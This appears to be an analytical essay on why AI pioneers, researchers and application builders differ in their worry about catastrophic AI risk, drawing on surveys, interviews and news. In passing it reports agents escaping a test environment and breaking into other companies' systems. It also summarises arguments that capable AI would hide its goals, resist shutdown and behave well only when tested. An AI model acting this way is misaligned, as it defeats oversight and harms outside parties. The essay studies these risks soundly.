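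Developers' reluctance to let AI run important systems supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect this kind of caution. But it protects less than it seems to, because AI-written code still reaches customers after a person approves it, so safety then depends on how well that person reviews the code. In the same survey, more than half of the employed developers who used coding agents said agents had helped with over 60% of their development tasks in the past month. As that share grows, reviewers will have to read more code that nobody on their team wrote.

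### Harm before anyone adopts the system

The other main objection to the normal-technology argument is that an AI system can do harm while still inside the company that develops it. Adoption figures can't be used to answer this objection, because slow adoption protects people only from harms that reach them through adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, which didn't require any hospital or bank to adopt anything.

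A frontier AI company is the first user of its own models. It can give a new system to its researchers the day training ends, without having to persuade customers and often without needing a regulator's approval. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed feared that such systems would speed up the development of their successors. If they do, the most important adoption could happen inside a few companies while everyone else is still running trials.

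Defenders of the normal-technology view can reasonably reply that OpenAI moved to contain its agents after the July break-in, as engineers have done with many other security failures, and that better isolation would make another break-in less likely. Research is also slowed by the need for computers, time and people who can judge the results of experiments. This reply depends on failures remaining small enough to notice and contain. Someone who expects that to hold for much more capable systems has good reason to be calm, but an application builder can't learn whether it will from her experience of hospital approvals and careful code review.

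## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

If the kind of work people do explains how much they worry about AI, people who have done similar research should be about equally worried. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their research on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity. LeCun isn't worried about that "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

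### Hinton's argument

Since 2023, Hinton has often pointed to an advantage of digital systems over brains. Identical copies of a neural network can learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. People have to explain things to each other in words, which is far slower. If 1,000 copies each practised for a day and combined the results without loss, every copy would have almost three years of practice. Hinton expects these systems to outthink people eventually and to become good at manipulating them. Such a system might not need to disable its off switch if it could persuade the person in charge not to press it.

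Hinton also gives a reason why a capable AI might act against people. In 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian account of an interview with Channel 4 News, he says that companies concentrate on making AI more intelligent and more determined to reach its goals, and that it could easily get rid of people who got in the way. He wants developers to train AI to behave well instead of pursuing goals regardless of the consequences. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that he has also proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". A mother looks after her baby even though she is far more capable.

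Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science". According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows that a 10% risk would be unacceptable, but it doesn't address Huang's objection, which is to the number itself. The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reports that Hinton concedes we may not know exactly how serious the risk is. His case therefore depends on the argument about goals, and the percentage only expresses how convincing he finds it.

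Hinton is less gloomy than the headlines about him. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he said that AI development can't stop, and that AI is too valuable in science and medicine to reject because of the risk. He wants companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and thinks there may be only one or two years left to prepare.

### Bengio's argument

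Bengio explains in more detail where an AI system's goals would come from. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model also reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then train the model further with rewards, using reinforcement learning. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that after training, the system goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand, as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

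Bengio also expects goal-seeking systems to resist being shut down, the argument Gates put to researchers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that while such a system is weaker than people, its best strategy is to hide its goals and cooperate. An agreement with people would probably last only until the system could be sure of winning a conflict. The paper adds that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, which are more useful and more dangerous. It gives no probability of disaster, but argues that when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown, developers should establish that an experiment is safe before they run it.

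Bengio proposes building systems that have no goals of their own. His "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without imitating it. Its training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle any actions.

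A guardrail would also check each answer before releasing it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure danger in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The system withholds an answer when

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it withholds the answer > *α*

Here *α* is a limit that people set. Suppose an answer about a virus would raise the probability of some harm from 0.1% to 1%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by about 2.3, so a system with *α* set to 1 would withhold the answer. If the probability rose only to 0.11%, the difference would be about 0.1 and the system would answer.

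The guardrail relies on the same predictor, so a dishonest predictor could defeat it. Bengio and his coauthors argue that training is very unlikely to produce one, because it could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many answers. If a disaster required ten particular errors, each with an independent 5% chance, all ten would occur about once in ten trillion cases. But errors may share a cause, and the proof depends on assumptions about how training works. It doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. So far, the method for labelling claims and facts is only a list of requirements. The 2025 paper adds that somebody could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened.

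### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument starts from the limits of language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Data from cameras and robots is messier than text and harder to predict, so he thinks larger language models will not learn enough about the physical world. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. On this view, companies that fear their next few models will escape human control are wrong about both the technology and the risk.

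LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is impossible. His company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which predict the consequences of possible actions and choose the best one. He hopes they will lead to systems that plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports.

LeCun has long argued that engineers can control such systems by building objectives and safety rules into the way they choose actions. In simplified form, the system would pick the action whose predicted outcome has the lowest value of

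task cost + safety cost

For a kitchen robot carrying hot oil, the shortest route would have a low task penalty. If a child were in the way, the safety penalty would be so high that the robot would choose another route. The safety rule would apply to every action, whereas a language model only learns safe behavior from examples and may behave differently in a new situation.

### Where they disagree

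If LeCun is right about language models, Hinton's one or two years is probably much too short. But Bengio and his coauthors think the danger grows as particular abilities improve, such as hacking and persuasion, rather than arriving at a single moment when AI becomes as intelligent as people. Observer's account of LeCun's views describes language models as already very good at coding, so a model could understand little about the physical world and still break into computers. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that recent progress in hacking and the attack on Hugging Face made him expect serious trouble sooner. The weaknesses of language models can't explain LeCun's long-term optimism, because he is trying to build systems that would plan much better than they do.

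They also interpret the July attack differently. LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", while Bengio says they coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI asked the agents to do well on a test but nobody asked them to attack another company to do it. LeCun's description isn't very reassuring, though, because Stuart Russell warned about AI that does exactly what people ask for. Hinton accepts that an agent is only imitating people's words when it writes "Oh my God", but he thinks it would be foolish to dismiss the agents' actions for that reason.

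LeCun's design would make the objectives explicit, which should make unexpected goals less likely. Bengio and his coauthors reply that people can't write down everything they find unacceptable, just as legislators can't write a law without loopholes. A rule against hitting children might not stop the kitchen robot from leaving hot oil where a child can reach it. LeCun doesn't fit neatly into Field's "tool" cluster, because he wants AI to have objectives but expects people to remain in control. His design also resembles Bengio's more than their public disagreement suggests. Both combine a model that predicts outcomes with an explicit check on actions, but Bengio wants much stronger assurance that the predictions are honest.

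The dispute is then about whether engineers can fix faults in time. LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed test environments. Hinton answers in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that people get no second chance if AI takes over. But he expects smaller disasters to come first. He compares the July attack with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and thinks an AI equivalent of Chernobyl might bring people to their senses. He and LeCun could therefore agree that engineers will learn from accidents, but disagree about whether they will learn enough before an irreversible one.

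Bengio's reply is more troubling for LeCun, because it questions whether engineers will see the faults. He compares current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while using detectors to catch speeding. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. If AI systems learn to behave well only during tests, a drop in observed faults doesn't show that they are becoming safer. LeCun's safety rules would also apply outside tests, but they work only if the system correctly predicts what its actions will do.

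### Careers and changes of mind

| Person | Main employers | Position on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | University of Toronto, and Google until 2023 | Has warned publicly since 2023 |
| Bengio | University of Montreal, and the nonprofit LawZero since 2025 | Changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 |
| LeCun | New York University, Facebook (now Meta) from 2013 to 2025, then AMI Labs | Dismissed the risk at Meta and still does |

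Hinton's career gives some support to the idea that employers influence what people say. Google bought his company for $44 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Джефри Хинтън*, and he left in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. But his fears had grown while he still worked there, so the job didn't prevent him from worrying.

Bengio stayed at his university, so leaving a company can't explain his change of mind. In *Bengio* (2026), a letter to AI researchers published in Transformer, he blames his earlier calm on "motivated reasoning". He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he assumed that others would solve any serious problem in time. After ChatGPT appeared, he realised that AI was much more advanced than he had thought. LeCun saw ChatGPT too and did not change his mind, so seeing a powerful system isn't enough to make a researcher worry.

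LeCun held the same view before and after leaving Meta, so his move is little evidence of whether employment affects researchers' views. Both he and Bengio now lead organisations that benefit from their opinions. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion for an alternative to language models. Bengio's LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that it received another 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany in September 2026. Both men held their views before raising this money, so they did not adopt them to raise it, but the money may make it harder for them to change their minds.

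LeCun offers a psychological explanation of his own. He says that people at AI companies who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often emphasises risks from AI, suffer from "paranoia". This can't explain the worry of Bengio, who says he changed his mind because of ChatGPT. Motivated reasoning could explain both LeCun's calm and Bengio's earlier calm, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Neither explanation, even if true, would show that the views it explains are wrong.

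Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Even if they had been chosen at random, two worried researchers out of three would be consistent with a true share of worried researchers anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Journalists also have a reason to quote pioneers who fear their own inventions or disagree with each other. The three cases cannot show whether general AI researchers worry more on average than application builders, but they show that people with similar research backgrounds can reach opposite conclusions.

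A survey of general AI researchers could also miss Hinton and Bengio, the two who are worried, because of what they do now. Bengio used to divide his time between making AI more intelligent and applying it to problems such as medicine and climate change. He now works on safety, so a survey that counts safety researchers separately would leave him out of the general group. Hinton is a retired professor and might not be surveyed at all. LeCun, who isn't worried, would still be counted.

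## Who enters each kind of work and what they stand to gain

Bengio moved into safety research because he had become worried about AI. If people often choose jobs based on their beliefs, general AI researchers and application builders could differ in how much they worry even if neither kind of work changes anyone's mind. Money and reputation may also influence what people in each group believe, or what they are willing to say.

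### How sorting alone can create a gap

An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose 10,000 young researchers each choose between general AI research and application building, and 30% of them expect AGI soon. Of the believers, 20% choose general research, compared with 4% of the rest. Whichever work they choose, 40% of the believers and 5% of the rest are worried about AI.

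| | General AI researchers | Application builders |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon | 600 | 2,400 |
| Don't expect AGI soon | 280 | 6,720 |
| Worried | 254 | 1,296 |
| Share worried | 29% | 14% |

Most of the believers become builders, but they still make up 68% of the general researchers and only 26% of the builders. General researchers are therefore twice as likely to be worried, although the work has had no effect on anyone. The gap is the product of two differences:

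gap in worry = (68% − 26%) × (40% − 5%) ≈ 15 percentage points

The first difference measures how strongly people sort themselves by belief, and the second measures how much more believers worry. If either is zero, sorting by belief produces no gap. The second difference is more doubtful, because many people who expect AGI are delighted about it. In the University College London survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. With these figures in place of 40% and 5%, the same sorting would produce a gap of less than two percentage points.

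AI Impacts makes a similar argument about forecasts. If only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, the field's forecasts will be too optimistic, even if forecasters in general are unbiased. This could explain why AGI researchers gave a median date of 2033 for human-level AI while other AI researchers gave 2051. AI Impacts also mentions another possible explanation, that one group has more information. Evidence of sorting wouldn't show which group is right, because some people may have entered the field after noticing something that others had missed.

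If sorting explains the gap, general researchers should already be more worried than builders when they start work. A survey could test this by questioning doctoral students before they choose a specialism and again several years later. If future researchers and future builders started out equally worried and their levels of worry diverged later, sorting at entry would not explain the gap. Comparing only researchers and builders who give the same date for AGI would be easier but less conclusive. The gap would disappear in the invented example, but it would also disappear if general research had convinced people that AGI was near and that belief had made them worry.

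### What the founders wanted

The founders of three frontier AI companies all expected general AI to be possible and important before they started. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman writes that he, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to replicate human intelligence, when almost nobody took the subject seriously. He says he saw "immense dangers" in it from the start.

Legg's career is a particularly clear example of sorting. He told TIME in 2023 that he had been working as a software engineer when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university and start a doctorate in AI in 2003.

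When Legg interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable with it. These conversations could also change minds. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking to Legg led her to worry about her children's future. A survey of DeepMind's staff would count her as worried but would not show whether the company had selected her for her worry or caused it.

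The founders of OpenAI combined similar expectations with a fear of their rivals. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which a lawsuit and OpenAI made public. The messages are better evidence of motives than the company's launch announcement, because Musk told Altman that the announcement's whole point was to attract talented people.

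A draft of that announcement admitted that OpenAI's pay would be low compared with other offers and expressed hope that the best researchers would care most about the goal. Low pay is an effective way to select believers, but the founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch because they had heard that DeepMind was planning large counteroffers. One candidate, who was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, hesitated over the pay cut. Anyone who accepted a cut that large probably believed in the project, though they might also have expected it to make them famous or rich later.

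Fear is most explicit at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they thought AI would more likely than not have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. It concedes that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". A company that recruits with such a document will attract people who already agree with it.

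Founders are an extreme case, though, and a company started by believers can later hire thousands of people who mainly want an interesting, well-paid job. By 2023, only around a quarter of DeepMind's employees, about 600 people, had joined an internal community that Legg started for staff passionate about AGI. People were probably most likely to choose general AI research out of belief when it was poorly paid and slightly embarrassing, so those who joined early should hold stronger views than those who joined after ChatGPT appeared.

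One report lends some support to this prediction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 social media post that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff have usually been there longer, but they may also know more about unreleased systems, and Marks probably hears most from colleagues who share his interest in safety. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, less experienced researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was riskier than more experienced researchers did. Companies could test the prediction by comparing concern among people who do the same work at the same level but joined in different years.

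Not all founders who expect AGI expect the worst. Legg gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem of making AGI behave as intended by 2028. People who choose general research because they believe in AGI can therefore be hopeful as well as frightened.

### Safety leaders as an extreme case

Selection for worry is strongest in groups that people rarely join unless they are already worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

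Readers objected to treating the results as expert opinion on AI in general. One pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see safety as urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. People who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend a summit on existential security. Another reader complained that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then gave them essays by prominent members of the same circle. Someone replied that many attendees had thought about the questions well before the meeting and probably answered them before reading most of the essays. The organisers had warned that the sample leans towards people who already consider the risks serious.

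The attendees could still be right, since oncologists also choose their field because they consider cancer important. But the attendees' answers can't be used to estimate how worried general AI researchers are. The gap between the summit's median and the conference authors' median gives an idea of how far selection can move an average when people are selected for worry itself, and not just for a related belief.

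The survey also gives some evidence on the second difference in the invented example, how much more the believers worry. Attendees who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so their dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in their estimates of risk. All of them expected AGI between 2027 and 2045, and a correlation is usually weaker when the answers span such a narrow range. The belief that AGI is near may well predict worry better in a wider population.

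### People who leave

Sorting continues after people start work. A general AI researcher who becomes frightened may resign or transfer to a safety team, and a survey that counts safety researchers separately will then no longer include her in the general group. In the invented example, suppose that half of the 254 worried general researchers move to safety work. Of the 753 general researchers who remain, 127 are worried, or 17%, so the gap with builders falls from 15 points to about 3 although nobody has become less worried. If worried builders also changed jobs, the gap would be wider than that.

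Such a survey would miss people like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He worked on pretraining, which makes him a general AI researcher, not a safety researcher. He had moved there from OpenAI because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In Nolan's account, he said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race.

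Moves like Coxon's from one company to another could help explain why Anthropic's employees signed the letter of July 2026 at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Such moves would also make the staff of one frontier company less worried on average and the staff of another more worried, without changing the average among all general AI researchers.

Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* reports that two other researchers, who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spoke publicly about the pace of AI development in the same week. But RMF24 describes Coxon as one of the first people to leave Anthropic because of the risks. More than a thousand staff signed the July letter, which they could do without giving up their jobs. So few resignations can hardly change the average opinion inside companies with thousands of employees.

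Transfers to safety teams may matter more than resignations, because a worried researcher gives up much less by transferring and transfers rarely make the news. Nobody outside the companies knows how common they are. Personnel records combined with an anonymous survey would show whether people who transfer or resign were more worried beforehand than colleagues who stayed. If they were not, departures would not be making general researchers as a group appear less worried.

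### Pay and shares

Most people in both groups would lose something if customers or governments decided that AI was too dangerous. A start-up founder who sells diagnostic software to hospitals has a financial reason to think AI is safe, and so does a researcher with shares in OpenAI. Someone who has spent twenty years on AI may also find it painful to think that the work could end in disaster.

Financial interest alone would probably make general researchers at frontier companies less worried about advanced AI than most builders. A programmer who adds a chatbot to an insurer's website could work on something else next year, and the insurer would survive. Much of a frontier researcher's wealth may be in shares of a single AI company. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic planned to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If general researchers do worry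 more, they do so despite this incentive, unless their worry is itself profitable.

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of such incentives early. In June 2015, Altman proposed giving researchers a large financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", paid in shares of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran. Musk objected that combining those shares with a nonprofit salary would confuse people's incentives in a different way. But OpenAI later gave staff shares in the company itself. Coxon still owns some, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

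Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, criticises the company's *Core views* for never discussing incentives. He argues that its founders, funders and employees all have strong reasons to speed up AI development, so a promise to resist those incentives needs a detailed justification. His argument gives good reason to doubt what a company will do, but weaker reason to doubt what its staff say they believe, since a person can fear a technology and still work on it because the pay is excellent.

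Shares may even keep worried people in their jobs. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports his argument that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. An equally frightened colleague might reasonably have waited two more months, and she would have counted among the worried staff during that time even if she kept quiet in public. Some people who left other companies before him resigned only after years, once they owned their shares. If money keeps worried people in their jobs, resignations should rise when staff can sell.

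To find out whether owning shares makes people worry less, a survey could ask general researchers and builders how much of their wealth depends on AI companies. If people with large holdings worried as much as colleagues who did the same work and held none, financial interest would not explain differences in worry. But holdings are not random, because optimists have more reason to accept shares in place of salary. A better test would compare people who joined a company just before and just after its value jumped. They probably had similar opinions when they arrived but stood to gain very different amounts.

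### Alarm as an advantage

Incentives can also work in the opposite direction if warnings help to sell AI, as the sceptics mentioned in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) suspect. Application builders have much less use for such warnings. A hospital choosing software to read scans wants to hear that it is accurate and routine, and a supplier who mentioned human extinction would probably lose the sale. If warnings are advertising, they should be common among people who speak for general AI research and rare among builders, which is the pattern the claim describes.

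Individuals can benefit too. Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days, and such attention can lead to invitations, a book or a new job. He gave up his Anthropic shares to make it, but one person's sacrifice is weak evidence about others who issue warnings.

Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but "express fear privately". If he is right, these people would sound more worried in private than in public, whereas sceptics who see the warnings as marketing would expect them to sound less worried.

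A survey could test this by randomly promising anonymity to half of the staff at a frontier company and telling the other half that their names will be published. If the anonymous half were just as alarmed, publicity would not explain the alarm. If they were more alarmed, Coxon's account would be more plausible. The same experiment with builders would show whether they hide their worries from customers. Field and colleagues kept their interviews anonymous but had no named answers to compare them with. Even anonymous answers can repeat a company's message, because employees may have come to believe it.

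Some staff also express alarm openly and keep their jobs. In response to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Speaking this openly may be easier at a company with a reputation for caution than at one that sells AI as harmless. But Hubinger and Marks are both safety researchers, so their statements don't show how freely Anthropic's general researchers can speak.

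### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman offers a psychological explanation for calm, "pessimism aversion", which he defines as the tendency to ignore, play down or reject stories that seem too negative. In his account, people are so afraid of a dark possibility that they look away from it and then reason badly about it. He considers this tendency most common among elites, people in secure and powerful positions who can cope with change as long as it doesn't threaten their view of the world.

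Suleyman gives two examples from his own experience. A few years after helping to found DeepMind, he told about a dozen technology founders, chief executives and technologists that AI could destroy privacy, spread misinformation and put many people out of work. They replied that economic data showed no sign of this, that AI would create new jobs, and that people had always found solutions. Some years later, he attended a university seminar where a professor warned that one person could probably kill a billion people with a virus made from synthetic DNA. The audience suggested reason after reason why this couldn't be true, and then everybody went out for dinner. He joined in, and admits he was stuck in the same habit "for too long".

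Aversion is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. The executives' point about economic data was a real argument, and it may have been correct at the time. Suleyman also applies the idea very widely. In their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs quote his complaint that critics of technology fall into the same trap when they write about problems instead of building something better. If the idea applies to executives, their critics and Suleyman himself, it can't easily explain why one group worries more than another.

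Pessimism aversion predicts that senior and successful people should be calmer than their juniors, among both general researchers and builders. It would predict a gap between the two groups only if builders were more secure or had more to lose from believing the bad news. Marks's remark that senior staff at AI developers are the most concerned counts against the prediction about seniority, at least for frontier companies. The executives in Suleyman's boardroom might fit it, but he doesn't say how many of them did research and how many sold products, and the warning at the seminar was about biology.

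An experiment could test whether people reject warnings about AI because they are afraid or because they disagree. Researchers and builders would read the same argument that AI might escape human control, and half of them, chosen at random, would also read about a practical way to prevent it. This remedy would have to leave the evidence for the danger unchanged, so that people who find the evidence weak would have no new reason to accept the argument. People who had found the argument too frightening to consider might then accept it. If the remedy made no difference to builders, pessimism aversion would be a poor explanation for their calm.

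## What the work itself shows people

People can start a job with no strong views about the future of AI and form them there. General AI researchers and application builders pay attention to different things, may read different papers and often use different systems. Their work could therefore lead them to different opinions even if they began equally worried and had the same money at stake.

### Today's failures and tomorrow's systems

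A builder who adapts a model to read hospital scans spends much of her week finding and fixing its mistakes, such as missing tumours in images from an older scanner. A researcher who trains general models is more likely to ask what the same method would do with ten times as much data and computing power. If he expects it to do much more, he has a reason to think about dangers that no current system poses.

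Jacob Steinhardt described a related contrast in *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of blog posts from early 2022. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach to AI safety start from real systems and look for problems that are already serious, or small ones that will probably grow. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with current technology. The best known is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, in which an AI meant to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

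An engineer and a philosopher might both worry about badly chosen objectives, the engineer because of Facebook's recommender system and the philosopher because of abstract arguments about superintelligence. The philosopher is more likely to see a threat to humanity's existence. They disagree more about reliability. When a self-driving car fails on an unfamiliar road, the philosopher may expect more data to fix the problem. She worries more about situations in which people can't provide the right data even in principle.

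Most general AI researchers don't fit Philosophy, so the split between Philosophy and Engineering doesn't match the split between researchers and application builders. Steinhardt estimated that the median machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for Philosophy. The 2016 AI Impacts survey also suggests this. Of the 118 conference authors asked how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstandings, most thought they largely did, and 74 explained what the misunderstandings were. In Grace's paraphrase, the most common view was that AI did well on a few examples but often failed on slight variations of them, and that even an AI that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. Many authors at those conferences develop general methods, but they were reasoning from AI's present failures, as builders supposedly do.

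Field also asked participants whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, and only 27% agreed. On his five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. The gap between academics and industry staff is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.35. These groups are poor substitutes for researchers and builders, but the results don't suggest that researchers in general expect today's methods to lead to AGI. That expectation may be common only among safety researchers and people who train the largest models.

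### How each approach can mislead

The Engineering approach goes wrong when a larger system behaves in a way that people couldn't have predicted from smaller ones. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt calls such changes "emergence". One of his examples is GPT-3's ability to translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Scores on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 5 to 25 between versions of the model with 100 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Anyone who had tested only the smallest versions would have concluded that the method barely worked.

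In another example, small networks were trained on artificial logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, they solved every problem they had practised on but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their results on new problems suddenly improved, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. A researcher who stopped training before this improvement would have reported that the networks could only memorise.

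Steinhardt adds that extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. His four main examples date from about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. This is weak evidence, since he chose the examples himself and recent surprises are easier to remember. He admits the list may be biased, but he expects a more careful one would show the same pattern. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't predict which new abilities will appear, and these could make AI more dangerous or easier to control.

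Application builders have an extra reason to underestimate future systems. The failures a builder knows about come from one model doing one job, and she has little reason to try tasks that her product doesn't need. A better model may no longer have many of those failures.

The Philosophy approach has the opposite weakness. It treats AI as a perfect optimiser, which lets people think about systems that don't exist yet but leaves out most of what they know about neural networks. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt lists three neglected facts: networks often apply what they have learned to new cases in natural ways, people can examine how networks represent information, and training changes networks smoothly. He thinks researchers who neglect these facts become too pessimistic. Thought experiments also tend to get details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far more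 powerful than any other technology, while Steinhardt expects many systems with a range of abilities.

He therefore combines several sources when he makes predictions. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, thought experiments 2, and six other sources a combined 1.7. Thought experiments receive about 19% of the total. The exact numbers matter less than his decision to consider both today's failures and dangers that nobody has observed.

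The two approaches also don't correspond neatly to calm and worry. One participant in Field's survey complained that a text predicting huge improvements within a few years had the same bad reasoning as Ray Kurzweil's books, which extrapolate the growth of computing power. Shane Legg, by contrast, read Kurzweil and went back to university to study AI. Extrapolation is the standard tool of the Engineering approach, but it can convince someone that AGI is near, and distrusting it can keep someone calm.

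### Exposure to arguments

People who know the AI safety literature tend to worry more, though the relationship was weak in Field's survey. This could explain a gap in worry between general AI researchers and builders only if researchers had come across its arguments more often and the arguments had made them more worried. For example, if 50% of researchers and 30% of builders had come across them, and this raised the share who are worried by 15 percentage points, the gap would be 20% of 15, or 3 points.

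There is little evidence that researchers in general are much more exposed. Among the academics in Field's survey, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He reports that industry staff rarely knew the more theoretical safety terms either. Researchers at frontier AI companies may be an exception, since those Field and two colleagues interviewed said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself.

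Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI researchers to software developers, since developers aren't automatically experts in cybersecurity. The comparison is fair as far as professional training goes, but a security expert can usually settle an argument by breaking into the software. AI safety researchers have had fewer such demonstrations, so a sceptic may know their arguments well and still find them speculative. One of Field's participants argued that intelligence and autonomy are independent and that language models have no motivations of their own, which looks more like disagreement than unfamiliarity.

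Two of Field's statements show where safety researchers differ from everybody else:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first statement is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. If reading about that idea persuaded people, safety researchers should agree with the statement much more than academics do, but the gap of 0.36 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.4. The gap on the off switch is 1.64, about three times its standard error. Many academics apparently accept that an AI might want to preserve itself but still expect that they could turn it off. Safety researchers may have learned from their reading why an off switch could fail, or they may have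 already doubted it and chosen their careers for that reason.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change what people read without changing who is interested. The organizers of a popular course on AI safety could allocate places by lottery and survey all the applicants a year later. Everyone who applied was interested, so a difference between those who won a place and those who didn't would come from the course. This would show how the arguments affect people who seek them out. To learn about less interested people, a university could require randomly chosen groups of engineering students to attend a lecture on AI risk.

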